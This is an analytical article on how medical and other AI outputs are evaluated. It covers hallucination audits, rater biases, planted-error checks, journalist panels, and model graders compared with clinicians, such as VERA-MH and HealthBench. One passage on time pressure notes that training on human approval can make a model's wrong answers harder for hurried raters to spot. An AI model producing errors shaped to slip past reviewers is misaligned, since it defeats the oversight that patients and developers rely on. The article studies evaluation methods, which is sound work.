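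The pooled rates combine several set-ups, so they do not describe any one system. In one set-up clinicians wrote the notes, and in another GPT-4 revised a note that already contained errors. A set-up in which GPT-4 extracted facts before writing the note produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The two best set-ups had one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes, and one of them had no major omissions. With so few notes, though, the true share of that set-up's notes with a major omission could be as high as 11%, with 95% confidence. The researchers also refined their prompts on the same consultations, so results on new consultations would probably be somewhat worse. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the original prompts.

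*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The pooled figure is at the bottom of that range. Asgari and colleagues give no measure of agreement between the two doctors, so it is hard to tell how much the rate depends on who did the labelling.

Some of their categories resemble coherence errors. Of the 191 hallucinations, 56 were denials of something said in the consultation, and 20 were claims about a cause that the transcript did not support. But the doctors compared these with the transcript rather than with the rest of the note.

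### A summary with two doses

In an invented example, a language model writes this discharge summary:

"Mrs Peeters, 78, came to hospital with dizziness and a pulse of 42. We halved her bisoprolol from 5 mg to 2.5 mg once daily, and her pulse rose to 64. She went home on day four, feeling well. Discharge medication: bisoprolol 5 mg once daily, apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Please check her pulse in one week."

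The summary is fluent, well organised and dangerous. Bisoprolol slows the heart, and a GP who copies the medication list will put her back on the dose that may have caused the dizziness. Whether a rating method catches this depends partly on the original letter:

| Method | The letter gives 2.5 mg throughout | The letter has the same contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Score for flow and organisation | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |
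| Overall quality rating | Catches it only if the rater notices | Catches it only if the rater notices |
| Question on whether the medication matches the letter (FRAIT) | Catches it as wrong content | May miss it |
| Labelling each sentence against the source (Asgari and colleagues) | Catches it as a hallucination | Misses it, because the letter supports both sentences |
| Comparing everything the summary says about each drug | Catches it | Catches it |

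The letter might well contain the same contradiction, for instance if a doctor copied the medication list from admission and forgot to update it. Splitting the summary into claims would not help either if a rater only checked each claim against the letter. A rater can make the comparison in the last row without the letter, but cannot tell from it which dose is right.

Software can make such comparisons. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, prompts a language model to extract 5 to 15 statements from an answer and look for contradictions between them. The model is also prompted to ignore any instructions the answer gives the user. That would be a serious gap in medical advice, where two instructions about how many tablets to take may contradict each other.

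False alarms are another problem. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o flagged about 79% of documents that contained a self-contradictory sentence, but also about 30% of those that did not. At those rates, if 5% of discharge summaries contradicted themselves, only about one in eight flags would be correct.

A specialised checker did far better on a narrower task. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) tested RAD-LINTER, which compares reports with evidence supplied from the image. The checker flagged 97.7% of the inconsistent items and 0.6% of the consistent ones. If 5% of items were inconsistent, about nine in ten of its flags would be correct, though real reports may be messier than the test items.

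### Asking the same question again

A rater who sees one answer cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer next time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Deschepper and colleagues set it to zero, as did Asgari and colleagues. This reduces the variation. The FRAIT raters saw only one summary of each letter, so the study did not measure how consistent repeated summaries would be.

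Rare errors take many repeats to find. If a model gives Mrs Peeters the wrong dose in one run out of ten, reviewers who check a single run will miss the error 90% of the time, and those who check five will miss it 59% of the time. They would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Researchers could save effort by having software list the doses from each run and asking clinicians to look only at those that differ. The runs should use the same settings as the product that patients or doctors will use.

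If two summaries of the same letter give different doses for the same prescription, at least one is wrong, but two different answers to an open question may both be reasonable. Consistent summaries can also be wrong, because a model may give the same incorrect dose every time.

### What a proof checker adds

Mathematicians have a stronger way to check the steps of an argument, using Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three papers by an internal model because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, but these three did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof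 is checked in Lean* (2026). When Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem as written in the code is proved, but people still have to check that it is the theorem the paper claims. Xena gives the example of a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows zeros. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

Clinical and legal reasoning have no equivalent, because there are no agreed axioms from which the right treatment or judgment follows. A valid proof stays valid whatever mathematicians discover later, but learning of an allergy can defeat a good reason to prescribe a drug. Lawyers argue over what counts as "reasonable" notice, and doctors weigh a risk of bleeding against a risk of stroke. Software can still check the formal parts, such as whether the tablets add up to the stated daily dose or whether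 a summary gives two different doses for one prescription. It could flag Mrs Peeters's conflicting bisoprolol doses, but someone would have to ask the ward which one the doctors intended.

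## What sways raters: confidence, labels and a stake in the result

Raters respond to an answer's tone and apparent source as well as its content. Adding raters will not remove a bias that most of them share, such as trusting confident answers. Researchers have measured several of these biases by changing one feature of an answer, such as its tone or supposed author, and keeping the rest as constant as they could.

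### Confident and fluent answers

One of the clearest experiments on tone is in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), though its models are long out of date. Five language models, including Llama 2 13B and Falcon 40B, wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told them to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers then checked the answers for seven kinds of error. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves.

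These are the shares of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three tones by error rate in the opposite order from the researchers. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of that rate in assertive answers. A developer who relied on the crowd's figures would have chosen the tone in which the researchers found the most errors.

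The researchers' percentages correspond to 6 of 48, 12 of 59 and 14 of 57 answers, too few to show that the assertive answers were less accurate. The evidence that tone affected the crowd workers is stronger. The gap between the two groups was 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 32 points. But the researchers knew their own hypothesis, and nobody can hide a text's tone from its reader. Outside experts unaware of the study's purpose would have been a better reference standard.

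Difficult vocabulary had less effect. The crowd workers found factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple language and 4.4% of those in complex language. Longer answers received higher quality scores until they became repetitive. Longer answers also tend to score higher on HealthBench.

A fault in one quality of an answer can also lower raters' judgments of its other qualities. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the models had written to a different question. The crowd workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though an off-topic answer can be true and consistent.

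Later work confirms that people pass texts containing errors, though it does not test the effect of tone. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source. A single unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful, but the human labels matched the average quality of the sentences, as scored by five language models, better than they matched this rule. A manual check found real factual errors in a substantial fraction of the summaries that people had labelled faithful.

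*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) suggests that the influence of style is limited. Three computer science graduates compared answers with copies containing added superficial cues, such as an appeal to authority. Across 250 pairs for each type of cue, they judged the two versions about equally factual. But seeing both versions side by side made it easy to notice that the facts were the same, whereas a rater who sees only the confident version has nothing to compare it with.

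### The same advice with a different author

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and told each of them that it came from a physician, an AI chatbot or both. A physician had checked the advice for accuracy. In the first of two experiments, with 1,050 people, those who saw the physician label rated the advice as more reliable than those who saw the AI label, by 0.28 standard deviations. This is a small effect. A random person from the physician group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI group about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. Saying that a physician had worked with the AI did not raise the ratings. The second experiment, with a representative British sample, gave similar results.

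Reis and colleagues had no unlabeled group, so their results cannot show whether the AI label lowered the ratings or the physician label raised them. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) included one. The study asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. On a five-point scale, the flawed comments averaged 3.35 when participants believed a person had written them, 2.53 when they believed an AI had, and 2.40 with no label. The labels made no real difference to the ratings of sound comments.

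In this experiment, the human label made people more lenient towards bad reasoning, while the AI label had little effect. In studies that compare chatbots with doctors or lawyers, raters who know the source may therefore overlook gaps in the professionals' arguments.

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when it was attributed to a nurse, but this effect was modest compared with that of how intuitive the advice seemed. Lay raters may therefore mark down correct but surprising advice even when its source is hidden. To judge it fairly, they would need a trustworthy reference to check it against.

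### Lay trust in inaccurate medical advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from an online health forum and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the answers. In one experiment, 96 laypeople each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them:

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
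|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The participants trusted the less accurate AI answers almost as much as the accurate ones. The difference in trustworthiness was 0.2 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and Shekar and colleagues do not report it as significant. The AI answers may have done well partly because they were clear. Participants found both kinds easier to understand than the doctors' answers, some of which were hurried and full of typing errors. Length does not explain the result, since all three groups of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words.

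However, "low accuracy" covers a wide range, including answers whose accuracy three of the four physicians marked as "maybe" and the fourth as "yes". The experiment shows that laypeople could not reproduce the physicians' distinction, which is a good reason not to use them as judges of medical accuracy. It does not show how often they would accept a clearly dangerous answer.

In a separate experiment with 100 people, randomly assigned labels had little effect overall, though people trusted the accurate AI answers more when told a doctor had written them. Only about a third of the participants saw each label, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Reis and colleagues found.

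### Does blinding work?

Shekar and colleagues also compared three physicians who knew the source of each answer with six who did not. Those who knew rated the AI answers as significantly less accurate than the doctors' answers, while the others found no significant difference. This is consistent with blinding removing a prejudice against AI, but the two groups consisted of different people, and the three had already rated the AI answers once. A much better test would randomly assign a larger group of physicians to see or not see the source.

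Blinding can also fail. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors rated answers by ChatGPT 3.5 and by physicians at a German advice centre to 70 questions about medicines that hospital staff had sent to the centre in 2023. The researchers had removed telltale sentences and shuffled the answers, but the raters still recognised between 98.6% and 100% of ChatGPT's. Length may have been one clue, since ChatGPT's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77.

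Researchers can measure such failures by asking raters to guess the source. For each source, Bang's blinding index is:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses, including "don't know"

A blinding index of 0 means that raters guessed the source no better than chance, and 1 means that every rater knew it. The rater who recognised 69 of ChatGPT's 70 answers had an index of 0.97. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists reviewed diagnostic material from software or junior colleagues, and the indices were 0.007 and −0.031. Blinding may be easier with such material than with free text.

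Some of what Krichevsky and colleagues found stands despite the failed blinding. For example, ChatGPT described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, which is wrong whether or not the raters knew the source. But the three raters, who also co-wrote the study, agreed poorly on which answers contained factual errors (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.486), so their expectations could have influenced how they judged the less obvious cases.

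Even when raters cannot identify the source of an answer, their guesses may correlate with their scores. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians guessed the source of psychological advice at about chance level, yet gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. They may have favoured experts, or they may have assumed that the advice they liked came from one. Either way, neither source should gain much advantage, because the clinicians misjudged advice from both.

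### Time pressure and planted errors

The evidence on time pressure is mostly indirect. Hosking and colleagues told their crowd workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them £0.60 per pair of answers. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked labels suggested by software tended slightly to report too few errors, which saved them work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Researchers have found that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers harder for hurried raters to spot.

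Researchers can check whether raters are careful enough by giving them some answers with known errors. The mismatched answers in Hosking and colleagues' study served this purpose, and the crowd workers scored them below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. Yet the study's crowd workers missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found. Catching an obvious error shows only that raters are paying attention, so researchers who want to test whether raters can find a wrong dose have to plant wrong doses in the answers.

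Planted errors also make it possible to correct the final count:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In an invented example, a hospital adds 20 summaries with planted dose errors and 50 that pharmacists have confirmed as correct to a large batch of ordinary summaries. The raters catch 12 of the 20 errors (60%), wrongly flag one of the 50 correct summaries (2%), and flag 10% of the ordinary ones. The estimated true error rate among the ordinary summaries is (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or about 14%. With only 20 planted errors, the detection rate could be from about 39% to 78%, so the true error rate could be between 11% and 22%. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

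Researchers could also use planted errors to test the effect of tone more cleanly than Hosking and colleagues did. They could write each error into a cautious and an assertive version of the same answer and show the two versions to different raters. Because they planted the errors themselves, there would be no dispute about which answers were wrong.

Raters can also mark many correct statements as errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of annotators passed the attention checks, and experts found that slightly over half of the passages they reviewed had been wrongly marked as errors. The researchers suspect that annotators marked a statement as wrong when they could not quickly find it in a long source text. Giving raters the source is therefore not always enough, and pointing them to the relevant passage might help.

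Known-answer checks can improve a panel if researchers act on the results. In *Play Favorites* (2025), researchers removed annotators who repeatedly failed attention checks and had other annotators redo their work. The final ratings matched those of a more experienced team 91% of the time on average. The study had no comparison panel without such checks, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

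In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited the draft removed the error, and the least experienced left it in. Six people are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a hospital could repeat the exercise with planted errors before relying on its staff to catch real ones.

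### Journalists judging AI answers about news

Raters who know the subject best may also have a stake in the result. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters judge more than 3,000 AI answers about news. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced the answers in May and June 2025. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives results for 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions.

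The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding value judgements that the source does not contain) and context. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

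The journalists' knowledge of their own reporting helped them find errors that others might miss. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France segment that the Radio France evaluator recognised as satire. In another case, from EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), ChatGPT made a false claim about bird flu restrictions in Shropshire, and a BBC journalist pointed out that the claim did not appear in the cited BBC article.

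But broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), announced that assistants do this "45% of the time" and described efforts to press regulators to act. The headline overstates the finding, because the 45% also includes answers with no links and answers with too little context. In the published counts, 288 answers (11%) had a significant accuracy problem that involved misreporting the broadcaster's own cited content. Altered quotes and misattributed opinions add to this.

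The organisers hid the assistants' names, and journalists at each broadcaster judged all four. General hostility to AI would therefore have raised the rate of significant issues for every assistant, so it cannot easily explain why the rate was 76% for Gemini and 30% to 37% for the others. It could still have raised the overall rate, because the journalists knew that every answer came from an AI. The organisers included no answers written by journalists, so the results don't show how often the same raters would have found significant issues in a colleague's work.

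EBU does not describe a second independent rating of each answer or report any measure of agreement between raters. Project teams rechecked every significant issue that the journalists had flagged, and a central team checked them again. This should have removed some false alarms, but the teams did not look in the same way for significant issues that the journalists had missed. The rechecking therefore probably lowered the number of significant issues reported, which counts against the suspicion that the broadcasters inflated it.

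The share of answers with a significant issue varied from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, a range of 41 percentage points. Each set contained about 120 answers, so chance alone would typically produce a range of about 18 points. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences, such as how well the assistants handle each language. The EBU acknowledges that differences in how strictly journalists applied the scale probably also contributed. Four broadcasters worked in English and could have measured this effect with little extra work by rating some of each other's answers.

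The finding on sourcing has some outside support. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* also reports that AI search engines invented links and cited copied versions of articles. But the magazine's readers and writers are journalists too, so this is not a fully independent check.

A better design would pair raters who know the material with independent ones. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, the physician who had asked each question and a randomly chosen colleague both rated the answers. A news study could similarly pair a journalist from the cited broadcaster with an outsider who has the cited articles. If the outsiders confirmed most of the extra errors that the insiders found, the insiders likely found them because they knew the source. The insiders' stake in the result would be a more serious concern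 if the outsiders rejected most of those errors. The same test would work for reviewers employed by the company whose product they are judging.

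## Model graders checked against clinicians: the VERA-MH study

Several of the evaluations above used a language model to score another model's answers, mainly because experts are expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reports that labelling by an oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 35 medical tests, used a jury of three models to score open-ended answers. It puts the cost at no more than $960 for each model tested, about the price of two hours of the oncologist's time. A model grader can also apply the same instructions to every new version of a chatbot, whereas a human panel would have to repeat its scoring each time.

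### Is it circular?

A model that can reliably tell good medical answers from bad ones could presumably write good ones, so a hospital might as well use the grader as its chatbot. If the grader can't tell them apart, its scores are of little use. The problem is most obvious when a model grades itself. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) used Ministral-14B to write medical answers and also included it in the five-model jury that scored them for harm. The median score decided the verdict, and Ministral-14B was one of the two jurors whose score was most often the median.

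The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than writing one. A proof checker, for example, can verify proofs it could not have found. A rubric also gives the grader information that the answering model did not have. To grade the lisinopril answer in the HealthBench example, a model only has to look for a mention of fainting, because a physician has already decided that fainting matters.

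Model graders have agreed closely with physicians on tasks like this. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a model that scored diagnoses matched a physician's verdict in 96.5% of 200 cases. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians on 93.1% of the answers (a kappa of 0.852).

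But this reply applies only to faults that the rubric describes. It is also weaker for vague criteria, since deciding whether an answer "conveys appropriate urgency" takes much the same medical judgement as writing it. Finding errors in general is harder still. In *MeditronFO*, two models that checked the medical training data found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. Graders should therefore be tested for each particular task, usually by comparing them with experts.

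### Ninety conversations about suicide risk

OpenAI has reported that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week indicate a suicide plan or intent. VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an automated test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. In the test, one language model plays the user, the chatbot replies, and another model, the "judge", grades the conversation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge with clinicians.

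Clinicians wrote ten user profiles, which ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk and from open to guarded. Three models each played every profile in conversation with three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview), which produced 90 conversations of up to 20 turns each.

The raters were two psychologists and four counsellors or therapists, each with at least eight years' experience. After training and practice, one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists independently rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot it came from. They rated the chatbot's behaviour on each of five dimensions as "best practice", as imperfect but unlikely to hurt anyone, or as having "high potential for harm". A fourth option, "not relevant", was mainly for conversations in which the user showed no sign of suicide risk. The worst fault determined the rating, so a sympathetic conversation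 that lacked a crisis number could still be rated as having high potential for harm.

The researchers checked for drift in the clinicians' standards by calculating agreement after every 30 conversations, and they gave the clinicians general feedback. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 for the first 30 conversations, 0.78 for the first 60 and 0.77 for all 90. Since the later figures include the earlier conversations, agreement was probably about 0.75 on both the second and third sets of 30. The drop may not be due to drift, because each set came from a different chatbot. The figures also don't show how far the clinicians would have drifted without the feedback.

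### How closely the judges matched the clinicians

Four models then graded the same conversations with the same form. Their agreement with the clinicians' majority rating ranged from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o, the judge Bentley and colleagues describe in most detail, reached 0.81.

This does not mean that GPT-4o was a better rater than the clinicians, who reached 0.77 with each other. A majority of three is less noisy than one person's opinion and therefore easier to agree with. A fairer comparison is between GPT-4o and individual clinicians. GPT-4o's rating differed from a clinician's in 232 of 1,350 pairs (17.2%), about as often as two clinicians differed from each other (229 of 1,350, or 17.0%).

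The overall figure hides a large difference on one dimension. These are the shares of ratings that were "high potential for harm", calculated from the published counts:

| Dimension | Example of a harmful fault | Clinicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Ignores a hint of suicidal thoughts | 1.5% | 0% |
| Confirms risk | Never asks whether the user is safe | 53.7% | 50.0% |
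| Guides to human care | Gives no valid crisis line | 49.6% | 55.6% |
| Supportive conversation | Blames the user | 0.7% | 0% |
| Follows AI boundaries | Diagnoses the user or describes suicide methods | 13.7% | 3.3% |

Clinicians gave this rating on boundaries about four times as often as GPT-4o did. Most of the gap came from chatbots that diagnosed the user with a specific condition. This was the reason for 27 of the clinicians' 270 ratings on this dimension and one of GPT-4o's 90. A developer who relied on GPT-4o's ratings would have largely missed the problem.

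The judges also missed some of the most serious cases. Of the 106 ratings where most clinicians chose "high potential for harm", GPT-5.2 matched 90 (84.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 82 (77.4%). Yet Sonnet had the highest overall agreement of the four judges as measured by alpha, which gives false alarms and missed dangers equal weight. A team that chose its judge by alpha alone would have picked the one that missed the most high-harm ratings.

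Bentley and colleagues describe the judge, GPT-4o, as mostly erring on the side of caution. The most common disagreement fits this description. In 46 pairs, GPT-4o rated a conversation as having "high potential for harm" and a clinician rated it as best practice. But across all pairs, only the clinician gave the "high potential for harm" rating 61 times, and only GPT-4o gave it 53 times.

When each model judge graded the conversations five times, its ratings were very consistent, with an alpha of 0.92 to 0.98. This consistency is useful for comparing versions of a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the ratings are correct, since a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

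Agreement between the judge and the clinicians also depended on the chatbot. With GPT-4o as the judge, alpha was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. Bias towards its own output is an unlikely explanation, because the other judges showed a similar pattern and the clinicians also agreed with each other most on GPT-4o's conversations. In practice rounds, the clinicians had been less consistent on long answers that covered many points. If newer chatbots write more such answers, the judge may be least reliable on those chatbots, which most need testing.

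All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company behind VERA-MH, so they may share habits and policies that outside clinicians don't. They rated the simulated users' way of communicating a median of 3 out of 5 for realism, and the simulated users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched the instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. The results support using the judge to apply this rubric to conversations like these, but they don't show that a chatbot with a good score keeps real users safer.

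### HealthBench's graders

OpenAI checked HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians with a measure called macro F1. For each label ("met" and "not met"), one calculates:

F1 = 2 × cases where both gave the label / (grader's uses of the label + physician's uses of the label)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so a grader that passes everything scores poorly. Such a grader would agree with HealthBench's physicians 77% of the time, because they passed 77% of cases, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

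Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 when its grades were compared with physicians' grades. The *MeditronFO* team ran a similar check on the open model Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues. But in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, the model graders scored lower than physicians, at 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 of the HealthBench conversations, compared with 0.728 for physicians against each other.

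A grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without having better judgement. Suppose three-quarters of physicians would pass an answer. Two physicians chosen at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but a grader that always gives the majority verdict would agree with a random physician 75% of the time. The grader would score higher even if the minority were right.

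The *MeditronFO* team also found that Gemma's scores were far from OpenAI's published ones. These are the results, out of 100, for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at its lowest reasoning setting:

| Grader | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Consensus criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (published by OpenAI) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

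Gemma scored the model 6.9 points higher than OpenAI did on the full test and 11.6 points higher on Hard, but 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria. OpenAI graded a different set of answers from the same model, which could explain a little of these differences. But Gemma and Qwen differed by 9.4 points on the full test even though they graded identical answers.

Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria that physicians had written for single conversations, which make up most of the test. The check against physicians could not have revealed this, because it covered only the 34 consensus criteria, on which Gemma was stricter. Without physicians' verdicts on the single-conversation criteria, nobody can tell which grader is more accurate on them. Scores are therefore comparable only when the same grader produced them, and even then the choice of grader can affect the comparison.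 In *ClinConsensus*, replacing the benchmark's own grader with GPT-5.1 lowered the share of criteria met for all 11 models compared and changed some of their ranks.

### Why matching the experts can be a low bar

MedHELM's jury had an ICC of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinician raters. Their other results make this hard to accept:

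| Agreement with clinicians (ICC) | Both sets | ACI-Bench | MEDIQA-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury of three models | 0.474 | 0.305 | 0.625 |
| BERTScore | 0.441 | 0.250 | 0.668 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.343 |
| Other clinicians | 0.426 | 0.458 | 0.520 |

BERTScore, which only measures how similar a text is in meaning to a reference text, also agreed with the clinicians slightly more than they agreed with each other. On ACI-Bench, the jury did worse than ROUGE-L, which counts overlapping words. Neither measure is adequate for deciding whether a medical answer is safe.

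The comparison used only 56 answers, and the 95% interval for the jury's ICC of 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69. Bedi and colleagues also rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread before calculating the ICC. This is reasonable for ranking answers, but the ICC would have been the same if the jury had scored every answer one point too high.

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (November 2026), Pakull, Warmer and colleagues studied what happens to decisions when a model replaces the experts. They tested six open models as judges of German texts that specialists at a university hospital had already rated. On two sets of summaries, the judges' chance-corrected agreement with the experts was between 0.62 and 0.87. Yet a judge chosen for its close match with the experts gave a different rating from theirs 57.2% of the time. The agreement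 coefficient gives partial credit for near misses, and this judge's misses were mostly in one direction. For instance, it usually rated the accuracy of report summaries too highly.

All six judges were also biased towards text written by a model. Experts chose the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while the selected judge chose it in only 66.3%. Combining several models in a panel did not remove this bias, because they all shared it.

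Pakull and colleagues could detect the bias because their experts did not share it. A mistake shared by the experts and the judge would have counted as agreement. When they disagree, the expert is sometimes wrong. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, describes a GPT-4o judge that flagged medicines wrongly included in an answer about asthma after human reviewers had missed them. A third expert could settle a sample of disagreements to show how often this happens. Finding shared mistakes is harder and requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as planted errors or patients' outcomes.

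### Correcting the grader with a few expert ratings

A biased grader can still be useful if experts measure its bias. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023 called prediction-powered inference. Experts rate a random sample of the answers, and the grader rates all of them:

estimate = mean model score on all answers + mean of (human score − model score) on the answers that both rated

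In an invented example, a hospital wants to know what share of 2,000 chatbot answers is safe. A model grader passes 90% of them. Clinicians rate a random 200, with these results:

| | Clinicians: safe | Clinicians: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: safe | 160 | 16 |
| Grader: unsafe | 4 | 20 |

The clinicians passed 164 of the 200 answers and the grader passed 176, so the mean difference is (164 − 176) / 200, or −0.06. Adding this to the grader's pass rate on all the answers, 0.90, gives a corrected estimate of 0.84. The clinicians' ratings alone would have given 0.82. The corrected estimate is higher because the grader passed 88% of the sample but 90% of all the answers, which suggests that the sampled answers were slightly worse than the rest.

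The estimate is unbiased however poor the grader is, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows for pass/fail verdicts. Its precision does depend on the grader:

variance = variance of model scores / number of all answers + variance of differences / number rated by both

Here the variance is 0.09 / 2,000 + 0.096 / 200, or about 0.00053, which gives a 95% margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, which makes little difference here. With the clinicians' 200 ratings alone, the margin would be 5.3 points. Using the grader improves precision about as much as adding 80 clinician ratings would. If the grader had disagreed with the clinicians on 4% of the answers instead of 10%, the improvement would have been equivalent to adding about 400 clinician ratings.

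If the grader and the clinicians had disagreed on more than about 14% of the answers, the corrected estimate would have been less precise than one based on the clinicians' ratings alone. HealthBench's physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases, so a grader that agrees with physicians only as often as they agree with each other would probably not make the estimate there more precise. Later versions of the method reduce this problem by giving an unreliable grader less weight.

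The method assumes that the answers rated by both clinicians and the model grader are a random sample of all the answers being evaluated. If clinicians rated only short answers, or only those the grader had flagged, the correction could be badly wrong. The method also assumes that the grader and its instructions stay the same. In VERA-MH, agreement varied between chatbots, so a correction measured on one chatbot may not work for another, and each new chatbot needs its own sample of clinician-rated answers.

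Most importantly, the method treats the clinicians' ratings as correct, so it moves the grader's average towards the average these clinicians would have given, including any mistakes they share. It corrects only the average, so the hospital would still not know which of the other 1,800 answers are unsafe.

Unell and colleagues estimate how well a grader agrees with experts by using other models' scores to choose which answers the experts rate. On average, this reduced the error by 18.7% compared with random selection. The method is attractive when a team can collect very few ratings, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased, and the sample doesn't meet the assumption behind prediction-powered inference.

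### Tests for replacing a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a formal test of whether a model may replace a human rater. The test leaves out each rater in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining raters about as well as the omitted rater does. This requires the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical.

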